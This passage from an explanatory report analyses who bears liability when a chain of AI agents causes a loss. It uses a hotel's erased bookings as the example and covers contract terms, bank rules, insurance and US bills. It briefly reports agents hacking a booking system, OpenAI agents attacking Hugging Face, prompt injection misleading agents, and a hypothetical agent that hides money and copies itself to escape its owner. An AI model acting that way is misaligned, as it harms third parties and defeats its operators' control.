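| American developer | Its home state, perhaps Germany | Probably German | Defective component | No sign of a defect in the model |

The guest has better options than the hotel does if the new product liability rules cover the agents and the reservation system. His loss would probably count as occurring in Germany whether the court looked at his home or at the hotel. If he lived in Vienna, the country would depend on which of the two the court used.

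The hotel may be the easiest party for him to sue. EU data protection law requires businesses to protect personal data against accidental loss. It also lets people sue where they live and claim for distress as well as financial loss, which matters here because the photographs had only sentimental value. The hotel could avoid liability by proving that it was in no way responsible for the loss. If it couldn't prove this, it would have to compensate him even though the chain had already harmed it too.

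If a manufacturer is outside the EU, the product liability rules let the guest claim against its importer or authorised representative, or in some cases a distributor. A judgment against such a company is enforceable throughout the EU, so he wouldn't need to go to court in Singapore or California.

In the guest's case, the American developer may have such a representative, because the AI Act requires most non-EU developers of general-purpose models to appoint one in the EU. A court might decide that this representative also counts as an authorised representative for product liability, although its appointment under the AI Act covers different tasks. The Singapore company only built an agent, so it may have no representative. If it had sold the specialist's services through a marketplace in the EU, the rules for distributors might let the guest sue the marketplace instead.

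### What is the Hague Conference doing about AI?

So far, the HCCH is only monitoring the subject. Its January 2026 report, *Private International Law Aspects of the Digital Economy*, discusses a 2024 United Nations model law that recognises contracts made by automated systems and attributes the systems' actions to people or companies. According to the report, it is unresolved where the parties to such contracts are located, and how to choose a court and a law if the contract names neither. The report also lists how existing cross-border rules apply to AI disputes as an open question, even after the AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive.

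In March, the HCCH's members asked its staff to continue monitoring AI and automated contracting and to report back in 2027, according to HCCH's *Conclusions & Decisions* (2026). The members will then decide whether to begin further work, which could include drafting common rules.

In a separate HCCH project that is further along, a working group has drafted a convention on parallel proceedings, in which courts in different countries hear the same or related disputes. This could easily happen with a chain, for example if the hotel sued in Germany while the French and Singapore companies sued each other in Singapore. In 2027, members will decide whether to take the draft to a formal negotiating meeting, which would be held that October or November. Countries would still have to join any resulting treaty, and the 2019 convention entered into force four years after its adoption.

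## Who bears the loss under contracts and insurance?

If the hotel decides that a lawsuit abroad would cost too much, it bears the €12,000 loss unless its insurance pays. Ordinary business interruption cover probably won't, because it generally requires physical damage to insured property. The other companies had used their standard terms to try to settle in advance who would pay. The booking agent accepted one set of those terms by itself.

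### When an agent's acceptance binds its user

American law recognised contracts made by software long before today's language models. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act dates from 1999, and every state has adopted it except New York, where the federal E-SIGN Act gives similar recognition. Under section 14, two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person knew what the agents were doing or read the terms. In their official comments, the drafters described software as a tool of whoever uses it. They also foresaw programs that would learn and act autonomously, and left courts to adapt the definition of "electronic agent".

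Section 10 covers mistakes, which Section 14 does not, but it mainly protects people from their own slips. Someone who types 11 rooms instead of 1 on an automated booking page can cancel if the page offered no chance to correct the error. They must report it promptly, return anything they received and not have benefited from it. If the customer's own agent orders 11 rooms, the customer must rely on the general law of mistake, which sometimes lets a party get out of a contract if the other side had reason to know of the error.

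Under the 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting from the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), an automated system's action counts as the action of the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. This applies even if the result was unexpected. But the other party can't rely on the action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it.

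Suppose a traveller tells her agent to spend at most €300, and it books a room for €420. The hotel couldn't have known about her limit, so the booking probably stands. If the agent instead books all fourteen of the hotel's rooms for one guest, any hotelier should suspect a mistake. The outcome is less clear if the hotel also uses an agent, since no person was there to suspect one. The Model Law has no force until a country enacts it, and it covers only the parties to the contract.

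In the hotel case, rules like these would probably bind the French company to the Singapore company's terms, although nobody in France read them. It is harder to treat the traveller as a party to those terms, because she didn't run the booking agent or know about the specialist. The French company could try to change this by writing into its own terms that the agent accepts other companies' conditions on her behalf.

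### What model developers promise

The terms that OpenAI and Anthropic used in 2025 show how little a customer can usually recover from a model developer. For American consumers, OpenAI capped its liability at $100 or what the customer had paid in the previous twelve months, whichever was greater. Anthropic's cap was similar but counted only six months. A subscriber paying $20 a month could therefore recover at most $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic, however much an agent's mistake cost. (OpenAI has separate terms for European consumers, whom the law protects more strongly against such limits.)

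For business customers, both developers generally capped liability at twelve months' fees. They also offered an indemnity, a promise to cover the customer against other people's legal claims, but only for claims that their services infringed intellectual property, such as copyright. The indemnity would not cover a company whose agent had erased a hotel's bookings.

Some contracts require the customer to indemnify the provider instead. OpenAI's business customers had to cover third-party claims about the applications they built. If the American developer in the hotel case used the same terms and the hotel sued it over the booking agent, the French company might have to pay the developer's costs as well as its own.

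Both developers also expected customers to check the results. OpenAI told users to evaluate a model's output, with human review where appropriate, before relying on it. Anthropic's consumer terms made users responsible for the actions its services took for them. A duty to review output works much less well for a chain of agents than for a person reading a draft letter, because the booking agent's main selling point is that nobody has to check each step.

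### Banks leave the loss with the customer

Under JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of use*, customers are responsible for errors when their agent misinterprets an instruction, does something unintended or exceeds its authority. The agent must also identify itself as an AI, label all its traffic and answer truthfully when asked whether it is human. According to PromptArmor's *How vendors deflect liability for AI risk*, no language model can meet this last condition every time. A customer could therefore break the terms without being careless.

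In October 2026, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank was also blocking outside agents from logging in to customers' accounts or acting on them (Hong, 2026, *You don’t want rogue agents*). Citi has a similar ban but lets customers share read-only data. Bank of America is limiting agents' access while it works out who is liable for payments that AI authorises (Albu, 2026, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*). Security may not be the only motive, since American banks have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more interest, Albu reports.

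By late November, JPMorgan, Citi and Bank of America were warning customers that they could be liable for an agent's mistakes, according to Hindustan Times' *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* (2026).

Wells Fargo changed its online access terms on 24 November. According to its summary, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), the bank may treat requests from a third-party AI tool as if they came directly from the customer. The clause itself is stricter, judging by the passages quoted in Faisal's *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (2026). The bank treats every instruction from an agent as authorised "without further verification", and it doesn't monitor agents for signs that prompt injection has misled them. A customer who switches an agent off must keep proof of it and stays responsible for the agent's actions until the bank knows. Under these terms,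 a signed mandate showing that the agent broke a spending limit wouldn't move the loss to the bank.

The rule isn't entirely new. The May version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) already made customers responsible for the people they allowed to use their accounts, even for transactions the customers "did not want or intend". But each of those people has a separate username, and the bank offers tools to restrict them to viewing the account. An agent that logs in with the customer's own password has no such limits, so the same rule is harsher for customers who use one. The May agreement also sends most disputes to arbitration and rules out class actions, so customers may have few chances to test the terms in court.

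Robinhood, a brokerage app, also leaves the risk with users, who assume "all risk for orders placed by your AI agent", according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*. But users can control that risk more easily because the agent trades from a separate account, and they can set hard spending limits and shut it off with one tap. Someone who puts $500 in that account knows roughly how much a mistake could cost.

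### When the law overrides the bank's terms

American consumers can't sign away their rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, which limits their losses from unauthorised transfers. Wells Fargo's new clause applies only "subject to applicable law or regulation", and JPMorgan's terms preserve the bank's legal duties to its clients. The banks' wording therefore matters less than whether the law treats an agent's payment as authorised.

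| Payment from | Usual limit on the customer's loss | Difficulty if an agent paid |
|---|---|---|
| US consumer bank account | $50 if the customer reports a lost or stolen login within two business days, up to $500 after that, and possibly more if the customer ignores a statement for 60 days | Giving the agent a login may make its payments authorised |
| US consumer credit card | $50 | Giving the agent the card number may give it apparent authority |
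| US business bank account | No such cap | The result depends largely on the contract and the bank's security procedure |
| EU consumer account | €50, unless the customer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence | The bank may argue that the customer consented, or was grossly negligent in sharing a password |

Under the rules for American bank accounts, if a customer gives a relative a bank card to withdraw $100 and the relative takes $1,000, the whole withdrawal counts as authorised, unless the customer had already told the bank to stop accepting the relative's transactions. Banks can argue that the same rule applies when a customer gives an AI agent a login. Customers can reply that an agent is software, not a person they chose to trust.

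It is harder still to decide who bears the loss from prompt injection. When a thief tricks a customer into revealing a login and then empties the account, the law generally treats the transfers as unauthorised. A thief who misleads the customer's agent doesn't need the login, because the agent sends the money itself. CBA, a trade body for American retail banks, considers it uncertain how existing consumer protection rules apply to agents' payments. Lawyers expect lawsuits over this, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*.

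### Why these terms don't bind the hotel

A contract can limit what its parties owe each other, but it generally can't take away the rights of someone who never agreed to it. The hotel didn't accept the developer's terms or the Singapore company's, so the liability caps in those terms don't limit any valid claim it has.

The caps still affect who pays in the end. Suppose the Singapore company charges €2 per booking change and caps its liability at a year's fees, and the French company's agent has sent it 300 changes. If a court orders the French company to pay the hotel €12,000, the French company can recover at most €600 under that contract and bears the other €11,400. It might recover more if the law allows companies that share responsibility for a loss to claim contributions from each other despite such a cap. An uncapped indemnity would help the French company only if the Singapore company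 had the money to pay.

An outsider can also write its own terms. Under JPMorgan's terms, anyone who accesses another person's account data through the bank's systems must cover the bank's resulting losses, and the bank treats the access itself as agreement. The hotel's reservation system could likewise have required outside agents to accept responsibility for any booking they changed by mistake. Making the agent accept the terms before each change would be safer than relying on access alone, because American courts often refuse to enforce online terms when the visitor had no clear notice of them. The hotel would then have had a contract claim for its lost income, which would largely avoid the usual limits on claims for pure economic loss.

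### What the new insurance exclusions remove

General liability insurance pays when a business injures someone, damages property or commits certain other wrongs, such as defamation. Many American insurers use standard forms from ISO, part of the data company Verisk. Since January 2026, ISO has offered three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest, form CG 40 47, removes all three kinds of cover for harm "arising out of" generative AI. CG 40 48 removes only the cover for "personal and advertising injury", the category that includes defamation. CG 35 08 is for policies that cover products and completed work.

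The forms define generative AI as a system that is trained on data and can create content or responses, such as text, images or code. Almost any agent that uses a language model fits this definition. American courts often read "arising out of" broadly, so an agent might need to play only a small part in an accident for the exclusion to apply. For example, if an agent marks a broken lift as repaired and a guest is hurt, an insurer could refuse to pay under CG 40 47, but the injury would still be covered under CG 40 48.

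In the hotel case, these exclusions would make little difference, because general liability insurance generally doesn't cover lost income without injury or property damage, and the standard form doesn't count electronic data as tangible property. The French company would instead need professional liability insurance (also called errors and omissions cover), which pays for financial losses caused by careless services. Some insurers have moved to exclude AI from that cover too. In 2025, the American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" exclusion for several kinds of policy, including professional liability. It applies to claims based on any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI. A company that sells an AI agent and buys a policy with that exclusion has almost no cover for its main business.

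### What specialist policies require

Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has offered it since 2018. It examines a model first and then pays if the model's performance falls below an agreed level. In 2025, Armilla, a Canadian company, worked with insurers at Lloyd's of London to launch a policy that covers legal claims when an AI system performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, ties its insurance to a standard for agents called AIUC-1, which requires audits and repeated testing.

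Testing gives companies a reason to fix weaknesses, but a policy tied to a performance threshold can leave the mistakes that matter most uncovered. Suppose the specialist agent handles 99.9% of booking changes correctly, and the policy pays only if the rate drops below 99%. The agent could erase a week of bookings and still be well above the threshold, so the policy would not pay.

In a chain, an insurer can test the booking agent but not a specialist that the agent hasn't found yet. The insurer could require the French company to use only approved specialists. It could also exclude losses that began with another company's agent, but that would remove the cover the French company needed here.

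### Why one fault could produce thousands of claims

Insurance works best when customers have accidents at different times. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of a €12,000 claim in a given year. It expects 100 claims, costing €1.2 million. If the claims are independent, the standard deviation is about 10 claims, so a year with more than 130 is very unlikely.

Now suppose that all 10,000 companies use the same model, and the only risk is a 1% chance each year of a fault that affects them all. The average is still 100 claims a year, but most years have none and a bad year has 10,000, costing €120 million. An insurer that kept only enough money for 130 claims would be ruined in a bad year.

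Even a weak connection between claims matters. For n companies that each have a probability p of a claim, with an average correlation of ρ between any two, the standard deviation is

√(np(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ))

A correlation of 0.01 between policies raises the standard deviation from 10 claims to 100. The 10,000 policies then spread the risk about as well as 99 independent ones. Selling more policies barely helps, because at that correlation no number of them can spread the risk better than 100 independent ones. Insuring companies that use different developers' models should help more, but those models share many errors too.

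An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* in 2025 that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of losses caused at once by the same AI failure. For this reason, the largest model developers are the hardest to insure. The *Financial Times* also reported that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said the amount was much lower.

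Insurers can limit their exposure by treating all claims from the same fault as one claim with one limit. If a developer had a $50 million limit and a faulty update caused 10,000 losses of $12,000 each, the policy would cover less than half of the $120 million total, even before legal costs. Compulsory insurance wouldn't solve this by itself, because a law can't easily make insurers offer enough cover.

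## How should liability be divided?

A liability rule should compensate victims like the hotel and make future accidents less likely, without making useful agents too expensive to run. One way to compare rules is to ask who could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. The Singapore company could have limited its agent to one booking change per request at almost no cost, and the hotel's software supplier could have required staff to confirm mass cancellations. The American developer would have had to make its model more careful in general, which is much harder and might not have helped.

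The company that could prevent the harm most cheaply may have no money, so a liability rule has to work even when someone can't pay, and with evidence that victims can get. If companies pay for what their logs reveal but not for having no logs, they have a reason to record as little as possible. Ramakrishnan, in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, discusses both insolvency and these "perverse incentives" about evidence.

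Liability also affects how much companies use agents. Suppose a booking change is worth $2, after costs, to the company and its customer combined, but causes an average of $3 of harm to outsiders even when the company takes every reasonable precaution. Under negligence, the company owes nothing for that harm and continues. Under strict liability, it has to pay the $3, so it stops. That is a good result unless each change also brings, say, $5 of benefits to people who don't pay for it, because the total benefits would then exceed the harm.

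### One loss and three companies

Suppose three companies cause a loss of $1 million. A court assigns 50% of the fault to company A, which is insolvent, 30% to company B and 20% to company C.

| Rule | A pays | B pays | C pays | Victim recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional liability | $0 | $300,000 | $200,000 | $500,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $0 | $600,000 | $400,000 | $1,000,000 |

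The table shows what each company pays once B and C have split A's half in proportion to their own fault.

Neither rule makes A more careful, because A pays nothing either way. Under proportional liability, B and C also have no reason to care whether their partners can pay. A company with few assets can undercut a well-insured competitor, because victims bear part of its risk. Under joint liability, B and C have a reason to check A's insurance before working with it. But if an agent picked A in the middle of a task, C may never have heard of A and could protect itself only by charging more or refusing such jobs.

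Joint liability can also encourage precautions. Suppose the loss has a 1% chance of happening each year, and C could prevent it with a check that costs $3,000 a year. The check is worthwhile because the expected loss is $10,000 a year. But under proportional liability, C's expected share is only $2,000, so C saves money by skipping the check. Under joint liability, with A insolvent, C's expected share is $4,000, which is more than the check costs. This effect is haphazard because it disappears if A can pay.

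The rule can be harsh on small firms. If C had only $300,000, A's insolvency would bankrupt C too, even though C was only 20% at fault. Some American states compromise by applying joint liability only to defendants above a certain share of the fault, often 50%. That wouldn't help this victim, because A is the only company with a share that large, and it can't pay.

### Strict liability for advanced AI

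Blasting carries strict liability because it remains seriously risky however careful everyone is. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, argues that advanced AI is also abnormally dangerous, because models are getting better at hacking and their guardrails are bound to be imperfect. Under strict liability, juries would not have to decipher the latest research to decide what reasonable care means. After the OpenAI breach, Hugging Face would not have had to prove what OpenAI's staff knew or should have done.

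Weil (2024) argues in *The Pros and Cons of California’s Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* that a law can't list the right precautions because nobody knows how to build highly reliable frontier systems. A developer that has to pay for harm whatever precautions it took has a reason to look for new ones. Weil responds to concerns about innovation by arguing that a system should still be profitable if it does more good than harm. This is true only if the developer can charge for enough of the good.

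Courts probably would not go this far without new legislation. Porcaro concedes that the doctrine has traditionally dealt with physical harm, so a court would have to stretch it to cover stolen data, and further still to cover the hotel's empty rooms. The activity must also be uncommon. Weil considers training the largest models obviously uncommon, but it is much less obvious that letting an agent change a booking is. The law professor Ryan Calo, quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, thinks courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they see AI as socially useful.

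State legislatures could divide liability by statute. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) is a model bill that would make developers of the largest models strictly liable for catastrophes. These include 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries, $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. All such developers that contributed to a model would be jointly and severally liable, and could seek contributions from one another. Contracts that shift these claims to customers would be void.

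The bill exempts companies that only deploy models or combine them into agents, although other laws would still apply to them. Porcaro suggests almost the opposite: holding the company that hosts a model and its user jointly liable. The developer is usually better able to pay for a catastrophe and to change the model, while the host and user control what the model can access. The bill would make no difference in the hotel case because the loss is far too small.

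### A defined standard of care

Under ordinary negligence law, companies have to guess what a court will later consider reasonable. A statute could instead list the precautions they must take. For handoffs between agents, the list could be short: require a booking number, cap the number of records one request can change, and keep a log. A small firm could look up its duties, and a victim could prove carelessness by pointing to a missing precaution.

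Voluntary standards may already affect who is held liable. According to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), American courts ask whether a practice is reasonable, not just common, so documents such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework could carry legal weight.

A safe harbour goes further and protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (Tech Newsday, 2026) describes an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would do this for developers of models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. The bill covers disasters such as those that cause 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. To be protected, a developer would have to show that it had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*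 (Munis, 2026) reports that OpenAI backed the bill in April, while Anthropic backed an opposing one.

The conditions in SB 3444 look too weak. Ordinary carelessness is neither intentional nor reckless, so a careless developer that had published its reports could escape liability for 100 deaths. Weil objected more generally to a California bill in 2024, warning that developers would focus on meeting formal requirements instead of making their systems safe. It is also very hard to prove that a safety plan was inadequate if nobody had yet thought of a better one.

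This objection is much stronger for new and dangerous abilities than for routine handoffs. Engineers already know several cheap precautions that would have saved the hotel's bookings, so a list of them could do a lot of good. The list should be a minimum, though. A company that knows its agent sometimes erases bookings shouldn't escape liability because the list doesn't mention that fault.

### A presumption against the orchestrator's developer

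Srinivasan's proposals address chains more directly. They would require a log of every handoff and an identity that links each agent to its developer. They would also have lawmakers decide how to divide liability when agents from several developers combine without a human's authorisation. One option is a rebuttable presumption that the developer of the orchestrating agent is primarily responsible.

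In the hotel case, that would be the French company, since its booking agent started the job and picked the specialist. The hotel could sue an identifiable company in the EU without first proving what happened in Singapore. The French company would have to produce evidence to avoid paying, but its log ends at the word "completed". After losing one such case, it would probably hire only specialists that provide full, signed records.

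A court can sometimes infer fault without such records. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that if an autonomous vehicle runs a red light, the event itself may be enough to establish fault. A week of erased bookings may also show that someone was at fault, but it doesn't show which of two companies it was. The presumption helps by giving the court a default answer.

The main objection is that a careful company may have to pay for someone else's mistake. The safest response for the French company would be to stop using other companies' agents, which would favour large firms that can build every agent themselves. The presumption also can't be applied to chains that have no orchestrator.

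Much would depend on what counts as rebuttal. If the French company could avoid liability by showing that its handoff was correct, the hotel would again have to pursue a claim in Singapore. A legislature could prevent this by requiring the French company to pay the hotel first and letting it recover the money from the Singapore company. The French company chose to use an agent that hires specialists, and it is better placed than the hotel to require insurance from them. But lawmakers should recognise that this would make the French company strictly liable for other companies' faults.

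Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would require an agent's provider to keep real-time records that the user can review, according to FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents*. The provider also could not pass authority to another agent without the user's specific consent. The records would help the hotel more than the consent requirement would, because the traveller would have had no way to judge whether an unknown specialist was reliable.

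### Liability on whoever runs the model

A simpler rule would make whoever deploys an AI system pay for any harm it does, without proof of fault. The online post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* compares this rule to the strict liability that often applies to owners of farm animals. The deployer decides which tools and accounts the agent can use, so the deployer can often prevent harm cheaply. The deployer also couldn't avoid liability by choosing an open model.

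But the deployer may be an ordinary person. Axios describes an Australian user who asked an agent for a place in a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. If the user ran the agent on a home computer, this rule would make them pay for an attack few people would expect from such a request. Businesses that deploy agents may not be able to inspect the underlying model either. According to the Future of Life Institute's bill, developers already use contracts to pass liability to companies with limited ability to test or safeguard the models.

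Another option is to move responsibility from the user to the developer as the agent becomes more autonomous. A user who approves every payment would bear more responsibility than one who only sets a goal. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes this approach to driving offences. When an authorised car drives itself, the person in the driving seat will generally not be criminally responsible for how it drives, and the company behind the system will answer to regulators.

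This approach puts responsibility on the party that makes the decisions, but autonomy is hard to measure. A company could add an approval screen to every step, knowing that most users will click through it, and then argue that the users were in control. The rule would also leave open the hardest question in a chain, which is how to divide responsibility between the French and Singapore companies. It would only move responsibility away from the traveller, who did nothing wrong anyway.

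### Open models and small firms

Developers of open-weight models publish the files needed to run them, so anyone can download and change a copy. The developer then can't monitor how people use the model, fix every copy or switch it off. Under the Future of Life Institute's bill, for five years after release, the developer would still be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes caused by the model or any model derived from it. Few companies would accept that risk for a model they give away.

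Weil would accept the loss of some open models. He argues that developers should restrict access to a model unless they are confident it can't cause enormous damage in the wrong hands. According to a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open models, which they say strengthen defences and transparency. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, doubts this, but his company sells access to closed models and competes with open ones.

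An American law might also just change which open models people use. A Chinese developer with no assets in the United States could ignore an American judgment, while an American competitor could not. Holding deployers liable avoids this problem, but these businesses may be too small to bear the cost.

The burden on small firms depends largely on whom the law covers. The Future of Life Institute's bill applies only to developers that have used more than about 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, which exempts almost all start-ups. But the computing power used in training is a poor guide to the danger of an agent with access to other people's records, and the Singapore company may never have trained a model.

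Strict liability for developers could hurt small firms in another way. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, warns that it might push AI companies into their customers' markets. If a developer has to pay for the mistakes of every travel agent built on its model, it may prefer to run its own travel service, where it controls the safeguards and keeps the profit.

The venture capital firm a16z argues that policymakers worry more about too much immunity than about too much legal risk because they remember Section 230, the law that protects online platforms from many claims over users' posts. The firm has large investments in AI and would benefit from lighter rules, but the risk it describes is real for a start-up that one lawsuit could bankrupt.

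### Compulsory insurance and near misses

Compulsory insurance would solve much of the problem in the three-company example. If A had to carry $500,000 of cover, the victim would recover the full million under either rule, and B and C would pay only for their own faults. Weil proposes that the required cover increase with a system's hazardous abilities. Developers would have to persuade an insurer to cover them before deployment, which would give a more cautious party a say in the decision.

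Compulsory insurance would require insurers to price the risk, and some are already excluding AI from their policies. A faulty model could also cause thousands of claims at once. If cover were scarce, the requirement could keep small firms out of the market, because insurers would prefer customers with long records and large safety teams. Requiring a modest minimum of cover for agents that can change other people's records would be more realistic than requiring full cover for catastrophes.

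Insurance can't cover the very largest losses. If a system has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion of harm, the expected harm is $100 million. But a developer worth $10 billion can lose only what it has, so its own expected loss is at most $10 million. In Noema, Weil argues that when a smaller accident reveals an uninsurable risk, courts should therefore hold the developer liable for creating that risk. They could do this with punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's actual loss.

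The Hugging Face breach might be an example, since the same loss of control could have done much more damage at a hospital or a power company. But a court would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that didn't happen, and reasonable experts' estimates could differ by a factor of 100. The threat of such an award could also discourage companies from reporting near misses.

### Agents with no owner

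All these rules work only if the victim has someone to sue. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, imagines an agent that moves money into a digital wallet only it controls and copies itself to a rented server. No one has documented such an agent, but Lopez sees no technical barrier to one. If nobody could trace where the agent came from, a victim would have no one to sue.

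Registration could make this less likely. In November, the Linux Foundation launched the Agent Name Service to help people find out who is behind an agent, much as domain names and security certificates do for websites. Warner's bill would create a government registry of trusted agents, according to a summary from the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026). An agent that has escaped its owner won't keep its registration up to date, but a hotel could still protect itself by refusing unregistered agents. Under the June draft, according to FindKnowDo, a platform could block an agent only if the agent was unregistered, the agent repeatedly enabled malicious activity or the user withdrew consent.

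Some people would go further and give such agents a legal status of their own. Victims would at least have something to claim against if an agent could own money, buy insurance and appear in court. But companies could avoid liability by giving a risky agent its own legal identity and almost no money. The Future of Life Institute's bill would rule this out by barring AI models from owning property or being parties to a lawsuit.

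For now, it seems better to hold whoever launched the agent liable, even after it escapes. Kahn notes that in many places a tiger's owner is liable if it hurts anyone, whatever precautions the owner took. Holding the launcher liable wouldn't help when nobody can identify who that is. A compensation fund paid for by the industry could cover those cases without giving the agent any legal status.

### Where the American debate stands

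Most of the bills in Congress are narrower than these proposals. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025 to classify AI systems as products. *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, 2025) compares a harmful AI system to a defective toy car. The act would not settle which company in a chain supplied the defective product. Ramakrishnan also lists open-source releases and internal deployment among the limits on the scope of product liability, and OpenAI's agents were still in internal testing when they attacked Hugging Face.

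That breach and others made the debate more urgent. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that in mid-September 2026, Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill. The two have also sponsored a bill that would have the Department of Energy set up a programme to test advanced AI.

Hawley then chaired a Senate hearing on rogue agents on 30 September. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), the law professor Paul Ohm told senators that existing tort law is flexible enough to deal with many AI cases, but that hacking laws may fail because they require proof of intent. He urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers. Most of the other Republicans on the panel put more weight on competing with China. A day earlier, President Trump had announced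 safety commitments by AI companies that he called "morally binding", but victims cannot enforce them in court.

By 1 October, Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy had introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would extend the federal hacking law, the CFAA, to the operators and developers of agents. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that the bill includes civil and criminal liability. According to 葉, operators would be liable if they knew their agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. Developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that the agent could hack.

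The "should have known" test would remove much of the difficulty over intent in a case like the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI could hardly deny knowing that agents taking a hacking test were able to hack. The test would help the hotel much less, because its reservation system let the specialist in and the damage was an accident.

The CLAIM Act, a draft from House Democrat Lori Trahan, might be more relevant to the hotel. Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* on 7 October that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. The top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate plan for catastrophic risks the same day, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

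OpenAI's position is unclear. Sam Altman has suggested a liability law for cyberattacks by AI, yet OpenAI supported the Illinois bill that would shield developers from some claims over far larger disasters. Altman declined Hawley's invitation to the September hearing, and OpenAI said the invitation had arrived only the Friday before. None of the federal bills appears to have become law by 6 December.
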